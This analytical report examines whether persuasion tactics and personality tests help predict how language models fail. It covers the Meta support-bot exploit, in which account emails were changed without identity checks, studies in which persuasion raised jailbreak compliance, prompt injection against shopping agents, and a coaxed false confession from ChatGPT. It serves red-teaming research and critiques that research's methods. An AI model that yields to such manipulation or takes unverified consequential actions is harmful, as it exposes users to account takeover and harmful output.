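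Krebs on Security (2026) reports that word of the method began to spread on Telegram on May 31, and says that changing the address was part of the assistant's standard password-reset process. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, the assistant made the change without verifying the person's identity. The claims coincided with the defacement of accounts belonging to the Obama White House and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People’s Instagram*, cautioned that the connection with those takeovers was unclear, but added that the flaw had existed for several months, according to Telegram messages reviewed by 404 Media. Meta later told the state of Maine that hackers had likely hijacked 20,225 accounts, according to Roth (2026), in *Hackers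 likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta’s AI chatbot*.

According to these accounts, nobody needed to flatter the assistant, impersonate an official or wear it down over a long conversation. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the exploit barely qualified as prompt injection. He thought the mistake was connecting a support chatbot to the account-recovery process in a way that let someone take over an account with a single request.

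A tester using Mindgard's scheme might have said that the assistant had a low verification appetite. That description would have been accurate, but training the assistant to be more suspicious would have been a poor remedy. Even if it wrongly granted only one request in 1,000, about 20 people would still have lost their accounts over 20,225 requests, and a request takes an attacker almost no effort. The reliable fix is for the account system to require proof of identity before it changes an address, regardless of the assistant's instructions. Meta blamed a bug for the exploit, which is consistent with such a check being missing.

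Mindgard similarly recommends explicit confirmation and verification before an AI system takes an action with side effects, along with strong isolation and the fewest privileges the job requires. The Meta case therefore supports the part of Mindgard's scheme that concerns ordinary software vulnerabilities, but not the psychometric part, because the attackers reportedly used no psychological pressure.

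The case also gives testers a reason to start with plain requests. Before profiling how a model responds to pressure, a tester can list every consequential action the system can take and try to trigger each one with a plain request from someone who has no right to it. These requests also serve as the control condition for a later profile. One of them would probably have been enough to find the flaw in Meta's assistant.

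## Do persuasion tactics that work on people work on models?

Several of them raise compliance on some models, but few experiments show why. Most of this research starts from the work of Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist who sorts the ways of getting people to say yes into seven principles:

- Authority: people defer to experts and officials.
- Commitment: people who have agreed to one thing try to act consistently with it.
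- Liking: people say yes more readily to those they like, including those who praise them.
- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return favours.
- Scarcity: people want something more when it is rare or time is short.
- Social proof: people take their cue from what others do.
- Unity: people favour members of their own group, such as their family.

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) used persuasion techniques from social science to rewrite harmful requests, before researchers began testing Cialdini's principles one by one.

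### "Call Me A Jerk"

In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, tested all seven principles on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They chose two requests that the model often refuses, one to insult the user and one to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. For each combination of request and principle, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control of similar length, tone and context that didn't. They ran each of the 28 prompts 1,000 times and used a judge model to determine whether GPT-4o mini had complied.

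Across the 28,000 conversations, the model complied 33.3% of the time with the control prompts and 72.0% of the time with the persuasive ones. The effect varied greatly by principle:

| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, persuasive | Drug, control | Drug, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
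| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

For the drug request, ordinary changes of wording moved the compliance rate as far as the strongest persuasion principle did. The control prompts all asked for the same information without the principle being tested, yet compliance ranged from 0.7% for the bare question to 99.9% for the liking control, which praised humans in general instead of the model.

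Only two pairs of prompts represent each principle, so a different way of citing an authority, for example, might work much better or not at all. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking of the principles. When they added three insults and two drugs to the tests, the average effect fell from 39 percentage points to 28. Commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the order of the others changed.

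The commitment tactic also had the weakest control condition. In the persuasive version, the model had already complied with a milder request of the same kind before the real one. The control had no earlier exchange, so the comparison can't separate pressure to be consistent from the effect of having a similar answer already in the conversation.

Meincke and colleagues call the model's behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it closely mimics human motivation and behaviour. They argue that a model becomes more likely to agree after a credential, a compliment or a favour because it was trained on many passages of human writing in which agreement follows such a cue. They don't claim that the model is conscious or has feelings, and on their account it could respond to praise as people do without enjoying it.

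### Did the effect shrink on newer models?

The same team later ran a larger study, which produced the figures of 35.3% and 51.3% that PsyPost reported. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, for help making six regulated substances from different drug categories. They used seven pairs of prompts and ran each prompt 500 times per model and substance, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

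The average effect was 16 points, compared with 39 in the first study. All 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, 19 of them statistically significant. *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, published by Knowledge at Wharton, part of the business school where several of the researchers work, also describes the effects as markedly weaker than before.

The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the team changed the requests, the prompts and the scoring as well as the models. The new scoring, for example, distinguished partial from full answers. The team also used a pilot to pick substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. This leaves room for persuasion to show an effect, but it means the 16 points may not apply to requests that models refuse almost every time.

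A pilot in the first paper allows a cleaner comparison because it used the same set-up on GPT-4o, a larger model of the same generation as GPT-4o mini. In 22 of 49 combinations of request and principle, GPT-4o either always complied with the control version or never complied with either version. In the other 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. Averaged over all 49, the increase would be at most about 6 points. The effect was therefore much smaller on a larger model even before the newer generation.

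Newer models may also resist obvious persuasion better than the 16 points suggest. Two of the researchers told PsyPost that compliance fell sharply when a newer model detected a tactic, so they had to write subtler versions. For scarcity, they hid the time pressure among routine technical details. The 16 points therefore measure the effect of tactics that the researchers had adapted to these models.

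The results by principle raise a further problem:

| Principle | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% |

In the example that Meincke and colleagues publish, the control for commitment is again just the bare question. If that holds for all six substances, asking plainly worked 47% of the time, more often than the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity. Those prompts did beat their own controls, which is the right test of whether the cue matters. But an attacker can choose to ask plainly, which would have worked better than using any of these four principles.

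The test of unity shows how a control can create an apparent effect. Knowledge at Wharton highlights a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when the request for one steroid came from an unfamiliar woman and 66% of the time when it came from a sister. The researchers attribute the difference to shared identity. But averaged over all models and substances, the sister's request succeeded about as often as the question alone (45% against 47%), and the stranger's succeeded half as often. A stranger who walks up and asks how to make a controlled drug is suspicious, so the stranger may have lowered compliance instead of the sister raising it. Testing a request from an ordinary classmate would help distinguish between these explanations.

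### A human tactic that backfires on some models

The seven principles leave out some well-known tactics, such as the door-in-the-face technique. A person first makes a request so large that the other refuses, then asks for the smaller thing they actually wanted. In the original 1975 experiment, this raised compliance from 16.7% to 50.0%, though later reviews found a smaller effect.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the door-in-the-face tactic on nine commercial models. The small request asked for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions. The large one asked the model to rank and name every member of the class, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Jordan used 60 pairs of requests, ran each pair ten times and counted a reply as compliant only if two judge models agreed.

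The technique raised compliance in four Anthropic models and lowered it in three other models. Claude Opus 5 gave the opinion 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger request, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Compliance also fell by about 16 percentage points in both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear change. Haiku 4.5 had been susceptible to all seven of Cialdini's principles, so a model that responds to some persuasion tactics as people do may respond to another in the opposite way.

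Jordan's controls are better than most at separating explanations. In one, the model first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. This lowered compliance on all nine models by 4 to 35 points, so the gains on the Anthropic models can't come merely from having an earlier exchange. In another, the model first refused a large request on an unrelated topic. Every model then complied less often than it did after refusing a large related request, which suggests that the retreat itself matters even where the technique lowers compliance overall.

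The security value of the technique seems small. Jordan also tested it on six models using requests from public benchmarks that they sometimes refused. None became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Most of those requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code, while the 60 constructed questions asked only for an opinion. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models complied every time with 263 of them. But the user then gets something different, so this doesn't show that the models were persuaded to provide what they had refused.

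### Does each model have a persuasive fingerprint?

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) tested whether six open models respond differently to the seven principles. An uncensored language model rewrote each of 520 harmful requests once for each principle. The researchers then ranked the principles for each tested model by how much harmful information its replies contained.

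Scarcity ranked first for Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, authority for Gemma 3 and Phi-4, and unity for DeepSeek-R1. Reciprocity ranked last for every model except Llama 3, for which authority ranked last. These differences are the best published support for the idea of a fingerprint, since every model received the same prompts.

The ranks alone don't show how stable a fingerprint is. Two principles with nearly equal scores could swap places in a second run, and the paper gives no margins of error for the order. One language model also wrote all the prompts, so scarcity could rank first for a target because the target responds to time pressure, or because of some habit of phrasing in that model's scarcity prompts. Using a second model to write the prompts, as the paper suggests, would help distinguish these explanations.

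The paper's headline comparison is also flawed, because it gave each plain request one try but counted a persuasive request as successful if any of its seven versions worked. The reported attack success rate was higher with persuasion on every model, for example 45.8% instead of 20.0% on Llama 3 and 29.4% instead of 0.8% on Phi-4. But if a plain request with a 20% chance of success were tried seven times, at least one try would succeed up to 79% of the time, so the Llama 3 result doesn't show that persuasion helped. The same is true of the results for Vicuna and DeepSeek-R1. On Phi-4, seven plain tries would succeed at most about 5% of the time, so rewriting the requests did help there, as it did on Llama 2 and Gemma 3. The study didn't test neutral rewrites, so those gains could have come from the persuasion or from the rewriting itself.

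Commitment was the strongest principle in both of Meincke's studies but ranked fifth or sixth of seven on every model Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam tested, probably because the tests differed. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam expressed commitment in the wording of a single prompt, while Meincke and colleagues had the model grant another request first. A profile that lists a model as "susceptible to commitment" therefore has to specify which form was tested.

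### Agents that shop for their users

Persuasion can also reach a model through material it reads while working for someone else. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which AI agents bought meals and home repairs from businesses also run by agents. Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. They claimed false awards (authority), invented reviews and customer numbers (social proof), or warned of dangers at competitors (loss framing, which appeals to the fear of losing something). Others used prompt injection.

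Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no effect from any tactic. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also largely resisted the three psychological tactics, though a strong prompt injection had some success against Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were far more vulnerable. Prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the manipulative businesses, and authority and social proof also increased payments to those businesses when GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B was buying.

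The weaker models may have accepted false evidence without deferring to anyone, since awards and good reviews would be sensible reasons to choose a restaurant if they were true. Accepting false evidence is still a vulnerability, but a developer would address it by having the agent verify claims, and training it to resist social pressure might not help.

When buying, all the models strongly preferred the first offer they received and chose it 60 to 100% of the time. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant to manipulation, always took the first offer in some conditions. A business could exploit this preference by replying quickly, without any persuasive language, and a profile built only from Cialdini's principles would miss the weakness.

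### ChatGPT under interrogation

In April 2026 The Intercept described an attempt to make ChatGPT falsely confess. Paul Heaton, a criminology researcher at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, accused it of hacking his email and texting his contacts, neither of which it could do. He used the Reid technique, a confrontational method that American police have used for decades and that has produced many false confessions.

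Heaton began with threats and bargains, such as telling ChatGPT that things would go better if it confessed. ChatGPT kept denying the accusation. He then turned to lies, which American police may legally tell suspects. He named a real OpenAI employee and claimed this person had told him about a flaw that made the hacking possible. ChatGPT still responded that the accusation was impossible, but added that it couldn't disprove the new claims. Finally, Heaton drafted a confession and revised it until ChatGPT endorsed it.

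The final text said that OpenAI's investigation had traced the messages to a system associated with the session, and added "I accept this conclusion". The Intercept calls this a confession, but it is hedged, since it attributes the finding to an investigation and describes no memory of the act. Someone who couldn't check their own records might reasonably accept a report from people who could.

Like Mindgard's success with Claude Sonnet 4.5, this case shows that a failure is possible but not how likely it is. It also doesn't show whether the interrogation contributed anything, because Heaton tried several tactics in sequence and reworded the confession as he went. The false report alone might have been enough. Giving ChatGPT the same false report in a polite opening message, over many fresh conversations, would test this.

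Saul Kassin, an expert on false confessions, told The Intercept that ChatGPT lacks the stress, fatigue and sleep deprivation that make people more likely to confess falsely, and asked who could be safe if even a chatbot can be made to confess. But that difference is also a reason to think that ChatGPT's statement had different causes from people's false confessions. If so, the case is weak evidence of how vulnerable people are.

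### What else could raise compliance?

A higher compliance rate after a persuasive cue shows that the wording matters. To infer that the model complied through the same process as a person, a researcher would have to rule out simpler explanations, each of which calls for its own control:

| Explanation | Why compliance might rise | Control that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A longer prompt can change the reply whatever it says | Neutral text of the same length |
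| Added context | An earlier answer gives the model a pattern to continue | An earlier exchange of the same length on an unrelated subject, and the similar answer shown as someone else's |
| Resemblance to training text | Agreement often follows this kind of phrasing in human writing | The familiar phrasing without its persuasive logic, such as an expert in an irrelevant field |
| Changed reading of intent | The cue makes a legitimate purpose seem more likely | The same information about purpose, stated without the social cue |

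Length is the easiest confound to control, and Meincke and colleagues matched it for most of their prompts. Added context remains a problem for commitment, the principle with the largest effect. Excluding commitment lowers the average effect from 39 to 30 points in one of their two studies and from 16 to 12 in the other.

Much of the apparent effect of authority or unity may come from a change in how the model interprets the user's intent. The social-proof control for insults in the first study is some evidence for this. The model was told that few other models had complied, which should reduce compliance if it follows the crowd, yet it complied 90.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the bare request. It was also told that the request was part of a study and that the user didn't mind. The model may therefore have treated the insult as harmless, in which case social proof could increase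 compliance only a little further.

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tests appeals to authority with a control that most persuasion studies lack. Hu and Qu asked six small open models questions with known answers, then inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer and asked again. When the lines were attributed to a panel of experts, the models abandoned 79.4% of their correct answers. When the same lines had no named source, the models still abandoned 66.5%. Asking the models to double-check changed 10.3%, and neutral text with the same number of lines changed 19.7%. About four fifths of the apparent deference to experts therefore occurred without any mention of experts. Attributing the wrong answer to a retrieved reference worked as well as the expert panel, at 80.4%, so the models may have been responding to anything that resembled evidence.

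These models are small, and changing an answer to a factual question differs from dropping a refusal, so the four fifths may not carry over to jailbreaks. The source still had some effect. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) likewise found that authority labels can pull open models towards an answer, correct or not. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that the models it tested gave more weight to sources labelled as human experts than to other language models. It interprets this as a learned rule of thumb, because the models faced no embarrassment or other social consequence for disagreeing. Similarly, two members of Meincke's team told PsyPost that citing a survey of people made a model more likely to comply, while citing a survey of AIs had no effect.

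Resemblance to training text is the explanation Meincke and colleagues favour, and the hardest to separate from the others. It is an alternative to the idea that a human process runs inside the model, but it is consistent with their finding that the behaviour looks human. Citing an expert in an irrelevant field would be a useful control, but it would not settle the question, because people sometimes defer to irrelevant credentials too.

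A stricter test is whether a tactic fails on models under the conditions that make it fail on people. The door-in-the-face technique generally works on people only if the same person makes both requests, with no delay between them. Researchers could change the requester or insert unrelated turns and see whether the increase in Opus 5's compliance disappears. If it did, the technique would resemble its human counterpart in when it fails as well as in raising compliance. That still wouldn't identify the cause, since psychologists have argued for fifty years over whether the technique works on people through guilt, a sense of fair exchange, contrast between the two requests or social responsibility.

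## Do personality tests predict how a model fails?

There is little evidence so far that personality tests help testers predict which adversarial requests a model will comply with. These tests are meant to describe the model itself, whereas persuasion experiments vary the request. A model can answer a questionnaire consistently but behave in ways that don't match its answers. Most experiments that connect personality with safety also assign the model a persona instead of measuring its default personality.

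### Reliability, construct validity and predictive validity

A test is reliable if it gives about the same score whenever nothing relevant has changed. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, gave ChatGPT a questionnaire about worry with a maximum score of 80. A GPT-5-class version with extended thinking scored 80 when they asked one question per message, but only 16, near the bottom of the scale, when they put all the questions in one message. ChatGPT often recognised complete questionnaires and then gave healthy-looking answers. Seeing all the questions at once shouldn't change how much a person worries, so the score was not reliable across formats.

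Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) scored DeepSeek-V3 on eight traits, each from 1 to 5. With no persona assigned, all eight scores fell between 2.78 and 3.37. DeepSeek-V3 might have an unusually average personality, or it might have chosen the middle option for nearly every statement, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

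Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts behaviour outside the test. If models that score high on agreeableness fail more often under flattery, the score has predictive validity for flattery attacks, even if the questionnaire measures something other than agreeableness. This makes predictive validity the most important of the three for a security tester. A score that changes with the format of the questions can't have much predictive validity.

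### Why researchers gave models questionnaires

Most of these studies use the Big Five, which describes human personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert and colleagues (2024) argued that standard questionnaires could serve as diagnostic tools for language models. They reasoned that a model picks up traces of the personalities, values and biases of the people who wrote its training text, so one can speak metaphorically of the model's traits.

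Fitz and colleagues also write that personality often predicts harmful behaviour in people better than intelligence does, while safety tests for AI concentrate on capability. *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), an early attempt to apply this idea, gave five models a questionnaire on the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. All five scored above the human average. This would matter for security if models with higher scores also did more harm, which a questionnaire can't establish by itself.

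*Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* (2025) goes further and claims that profiling a target model's psychological weaknesses first makes an attack on it more successful.

### Steady answers that don't match behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct check of whether personality test scores predict a model's behavior. It first compares six base models, trained only to predict text, with their chat versions. Each model answered every question on a Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire 27 times, under varied system prompts and temperatures.

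The chat versions were more consistent on five of the six traits, although the paper reports the fall in variability as 40 to 45% in one place and 60 to 66% in another. Their trait scores correlated roughly as people's do; for example, self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism. This is some evidence of construct validity, but a model could also have learned from text which descriptions go together.

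Han and colleagues then gave 12 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks adapted from psychology. In the sycophancy task, each model answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again with a user's opposing opinion added, and the researchers recorded whether its answer changed. Other tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, stereotyped associations, and whether the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy and stayed the same on review.

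About 24% of the tested links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. If no real links existed, only about 5% should have been, so some scores probably relate to some behaviour. Of the significant links, 52% ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A tester could use a link that ran in the opposite direction if it held across models, but the directions varied between traits, tasks and model families.

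The largest models did somewhat better. The share of links in the human direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance. With 12 independent models, the probability that at least one would appear clearly above chance by luck is about 26%. The result could be a fluke or the start of a trend, and the only way to find out is to repeat the test on current models.

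A more important limit for profiling is that Han and colleagues compared each model only with itself, relating its behaviour to its scores across different prompts, temperatures and repeats. This tests whether a model becomes more sycophantic under the settings in which it describes itself as more agreeable. A tester choosing attacks instead wants to know whether a model that scores higher than other models also fails more. The tasks also did not include any attacks. The study is good evidence against taking self-descriptions at face value, but weaker evidence about differences between models.

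In a final experiment, the researchers assigned personas and tested how well each score indicated that a persona was in use. A rise of one standard deviation in reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the agreeable persona was in use by about 52. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03, indistinguishable from no effect. Across three wordings of the persona, the highest figure for sycophancy was about 1.4.

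### Low conscientiousness and safety scores

Fitz and colleagues found much larger effects of personas. They had GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models each answer as a character with a high, medium or low level of one trait. For low conscientiousness, the system prompt described someone extremely careless, lazy and irresponsible. The models' self-descriptions on a 300-item questionnaire shifted as intended.

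The outcome measures were mostly multiple-choice tests: TruthfulQA, on common false beliefs; ETHICS, on moral judgement; WMDP, on knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks; and MMLU, on general knowledge. A further test challenged the model's answers to see whether it would back down. The paper's text reports that low conscientiousness cost three models 20 to 40 percentage points on safety tests. Its robustness check, which averages over many wordings of the persona, gives smaller differences on most of them:

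| Measure | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, correct | 79.9% | 66.5% |
| ETHICS (common-sense morality), correct | 69.2% | 54.9% |
| WMDP (biology), correct | 84.9% | 82.3% |
| MMLU, correct | 86.2% | 82.2% |
| Admits a mistake when challenged | 29.3% | 76.1% |

The paper gives two different gaps for MMLU, 14.6 points in a worked example and 4.0 points in the table. It also counts the lower WMDP score as a loss of safety, although a model that answers fewer questions about weapons correctly is, if anything, less dangerous. The largest change is in how often the model backed down, which is the closest of these measures to giving way under pressure.

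Part of the decline may be the model following its instructions, since a careless character will take a test carelessly. But carelessness can't explain all of it. A persona with low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism lowered GPT-4.1's score by 26.4 points on common-sense morality and by less than 3 on MMLU, so the model evidently played an immoral character rather than an incompetent one. However, choosing the wrong answer in an ethics quiz isn't the same as helping with a crime, and the study included no jailbreaks.

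Han and colleagues saw hardly any change in behaviour, unlike Fitz and colleagues. This may be because Han and colleagues made models more agreeable and more self-controlled, and chat models already score high on agreeableness. Fitz and colleagues also pushed models towards traits that training discourages, and used the most extreme wording available.

### An assigned persona is not the default one

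We can learn little from either result about a model that has no assigned persona. Fitz and colleagues' prompt lowered GPT-4.1's conscientiousness score from 4.05 to about 1.1. That drop is more than four times the widest gap between the default scores of their five models, which ranged from 3.37 to 4.05.

Moving from the high to the low persona covers about 3.9 points on GPT-4.1's scale and goes with a fall of about 13 points on TruthfulQA. No one has shown that this effect is linear or that it applies to default scores. If both were true, the widest gap between default scores, 0.68 points, would correspond to little more than 2 points on TruthfulQA. Attack success rates differ between models by far more than that.

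A persona experiment changes the instructions and keeps the model fixed, so it measures the effect of the instructions. Default models differ from one another in training data, safety training and size, any of which could change both the questionnaire score and the failure rate. A low-scoring model could therefore fail often for a reason unrelated to the trait.

Persona experiments are directly useful when a product has a persona. If a company tells its chatbot to act as a cheeky, sarcastic companion, testers should attack the chatbot in that persona rather than the underlying model without it.

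### Personas under pressure

*Bullying the Machine* (Xu, Sanghi and Kankanhalli, 2025) tested personas under attack. One language model, Mistral-7B, tried over five rounds to get harmful material from another. The targets were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-14B and Qwen-3-32B, each with its default persona or with one Big Five trait strengthened or weakened. The attacker used one of nine kinds of bullying, such as ridicule or threats, or just repeated the request. A conversation counted as a failure if a judge model, Llama Guard 3, flagged any of the target's replies.

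Across the four targets, weaker agreeableness, weaker conscientiousness and stronger extraversion tended to raise the failure rate, and the opposite changes tended to lower it. Xu and colleagues compare this with research linking the same traits to people's vulnerability to bullying. NUS Computing's *Bullying the Machine* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, acknowledges that the result for agreeableness may seem backwards, since one might expect agreeable characters to comply more readily. A tester who expected this would have chosen a persona that tended to fail less often.

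The pattern was much less regular in a larger test with 520 harmful goals, to which the researchers added a fifth target, Gemma-3. The table gives the percentage of conversations with a failure:

| Target | Repetition: default | Repetition: low agreeableness | Repetition: low conscientiousness | Ridicule: default | Ridicule: low agreeableness | Ridicule: low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
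| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 43.1 | 54.2 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 30.0 | 23.5 | 34.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 41.0 | 39.8 | 38.3 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.4 | 3.3 | 19.6 | 53.1 | 43.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-3 | 49.0 | 4.2 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 56.2 | 52.5 |

The low-agreeableness persona clearly raised the failure rate in five of its ten comparisons and clearly lowered it in three. The other two differences are small enough to be chance. The largest change went against the pattern, with Gemma-3's failure rate falling from 49% to 4% under plain repetition. The rule that Xu and colleagues derived from four models therefore failed badly in one of its two tests on a new model.

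The choice of tactic often mattered more than the persona. Without any persona, ridicule raised Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate from 2% to 43% and lowered Qwen-2.5-14B's from 41% to 8%. The effect of ridicule therefore depended heavily on the model, and a tester would discover this by trying both tactics, without knowing anything about personality.

A check in the paper's appendix also counts against using the questionnaire score as a predictor. Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a Big Five questionnaire under each persona. Its agreeableness score was 38.7 by default, 49.0 with the high-agreeableness persona and 47.7 with the high-extraversion one. The last two scores are nearly equal, but across the targets the high-agreeableness persona tended to lower the failure rate and the high-extraversion persona tended to raise it.

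The judge, Llama Guard 3, may have inflated the measured effect of some personas. It flags 14 types of unsafe language, including hate speech, so a rude character who insulted the attacker could count as a failure without giving any harmful help. The persona prompts also placed the target in a role-playing game, and role play can weaken refusals by itself. Comparing high and low levels of a trait is therefore more reliable than comparing either with the default.

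### Chatbots as therapy clients

Khadangi and colleagues' study of chatbots as therapy clients attracted much more attention. Dolan covered it for PsyPost in September 2026 in *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch*, two months after the researchers added a series of experiments. The researchers addressed each chatbot as a client, asked it open questions like those therapists use, and then gave it clinical questionnaires.

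ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini described their early training as a chaotic childhood, later training as punishment, safety testing as betrayal, and replacement by a newer model as a threat. No prompt suggested these stories. Claude repeatedly declined the role and said that it had no feelings to report.

The experiments consisted of 525 sessions. Researchers who didn't know the experimental condition coded the answers for eleven recurring themes, including shame, vigilance, constraints and pressure from evaluation. Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", a pattern of output organised around the tension between being useful and being constrained. They don't claim that the models suffer or are conscious. Their main evidence is that the themes persisted when each question came in a fresh conversation, when the therapist contradicted the story, when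 the researchers banned technical vocabulary, and when a performance review replaced the therapy.

On the other reading, the models were playing the role of a therapy client. They learned how clients talk from many accounts of therapy, and they combined this with information that they are trained systems. GeekWeek's *ChatGPT i Grok przeszły psychoterapię. Mają zaburzenia tak jak ludzie?*, a Polish article on the study, takes this view, attributing the answers to imitation of human language.

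The questionnaire results fit the second reading well. In 100 of the sessions, the researchers varied only the interviewer's manner before giving the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. The mean score was 13.1 with a warm therapist and 14.0 with one who reframed the answers in the style of cognitive therapy. Both scores would indicate moderate anxiety in a person. The mean was 0.04 with a neutral interviewer and 0 with one who declined emotional involvement. The models recognised the questionnaire every time. The score evidently depended on the kind of conversation, so it can't measure a lasting trait.

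The recurring themes are harder to explain away, but the evidence for a schema is weaker than the paper suggests. Its own summary of ten tests marks none as inconsistent with role play. One of those tests finds the same number of themes in the first answer of a continuous conversation as in the first answer of a series of fresh ones. That result was almost guaranteed, because a first answer has no earlier conversation behind it in either condition. Khadangi and colleagues acknowledge a different flaw in the contradiction test, where the correcting message mentioned punishment and training and so may have led the model to keep raising those themes.

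Several of the themes are also true, since chatbots are trained, evaluated and constrained. When the researchers made the models write about themselves in the third person and without emotion, shame disappeared from all 175 answers, while 99% mentioned limits or constraints. A model with no inner conflict would produce that result if it described itself accurately. Asking each chatbot to answer as a rival company's chatbot would be a useful control. If the same themes appeared, they would be part of a general script about chatbots.

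The study offers little for a vulnerability profile. The three models' theme profiles were nearly identical, with similarity scores of 0.95 to 0.97 on a measure where 1 means the same mix of themes. The paper's subtitle mentions "jailbreaks", but its main outcomes are self-descriptions and questionnaire scores, which don't show whether a chatbot that talks about shame is easier to push into giving harmful help. Dolan stresses a different risk, to people who seek mental health support from a chatbot that presents itself as traumatised.

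### Human tests or tests built for AI

Some critics object to using human tests on models at all. Sühr and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, argue that scores from a test calibrated on a human population have no established meaning for anything else. For example, the GAD-7's cut-offs for mild, moderate and severe anxiety come from human patients, and Khadangi and colleagues had to replace phrases such as "over the past week" with references to recent interactions with users before a chatbot could sensibly answer.

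The Big Five came from studying how people describe one another. Fitz and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work and cite analyses of model outputs that found partly different dimensions. A scheme derived from models might, for example, separate how readily a model switches persona from how readily it accepts unverified claims. No human questionnaire was designed to make that distinction.

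Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, takes a middle position with a "dual-validity" framework, which requires both sound measurement and sound causal inference, with stronger evidence for more ambitious claims. Using a model to sort texts may require only a check of its accuracy, while claiming that it simulates anxiety requires far more. By that standard, reporting that a model scored 13 on the GAD-7 requires only a record of the conditions, but claiming that the model is anxious and will therefore give in to threats requires evidence about the trait, the behaviour and the connection between them.

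A new test built for AI would have to pass the same checks of reliability and validity as an old one. Mindgard's dimensions, for example, still lack published evidence that they predict how a model fails.

### How many models a correlation needs

Even a good test is hard to validate, because there are few models to validate it on. Suppose a tester gives ten models a questionnaire, measures their failure rates under flattery and finds a correlation of 0.5 between agreeableness and failure. To calculate a margin of error, statisticians first transform the correlation r:

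z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

For r = 0.5, z is 0.55. With n models, its standard error is roughly 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.38 for ten models, so the 95% interval for z is −0.19 to 1.29. Converted back to a correlation, the interval is about −0.2 to 0.9. The data are compatible with a slight negative relation, no relation, or a positive relation so strong that the questionnaire would nearly replace the attacks.

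A study that observed a correlation of 0.5 would need at least 16 models for the confidence interval to exclude zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, a study would need about 29 models.

Unreliable measurement raises the number further. On average,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the failure rates),

where reliability runs from 0 to 1. With values of 0.6 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.35, and the study would need about 63 models.

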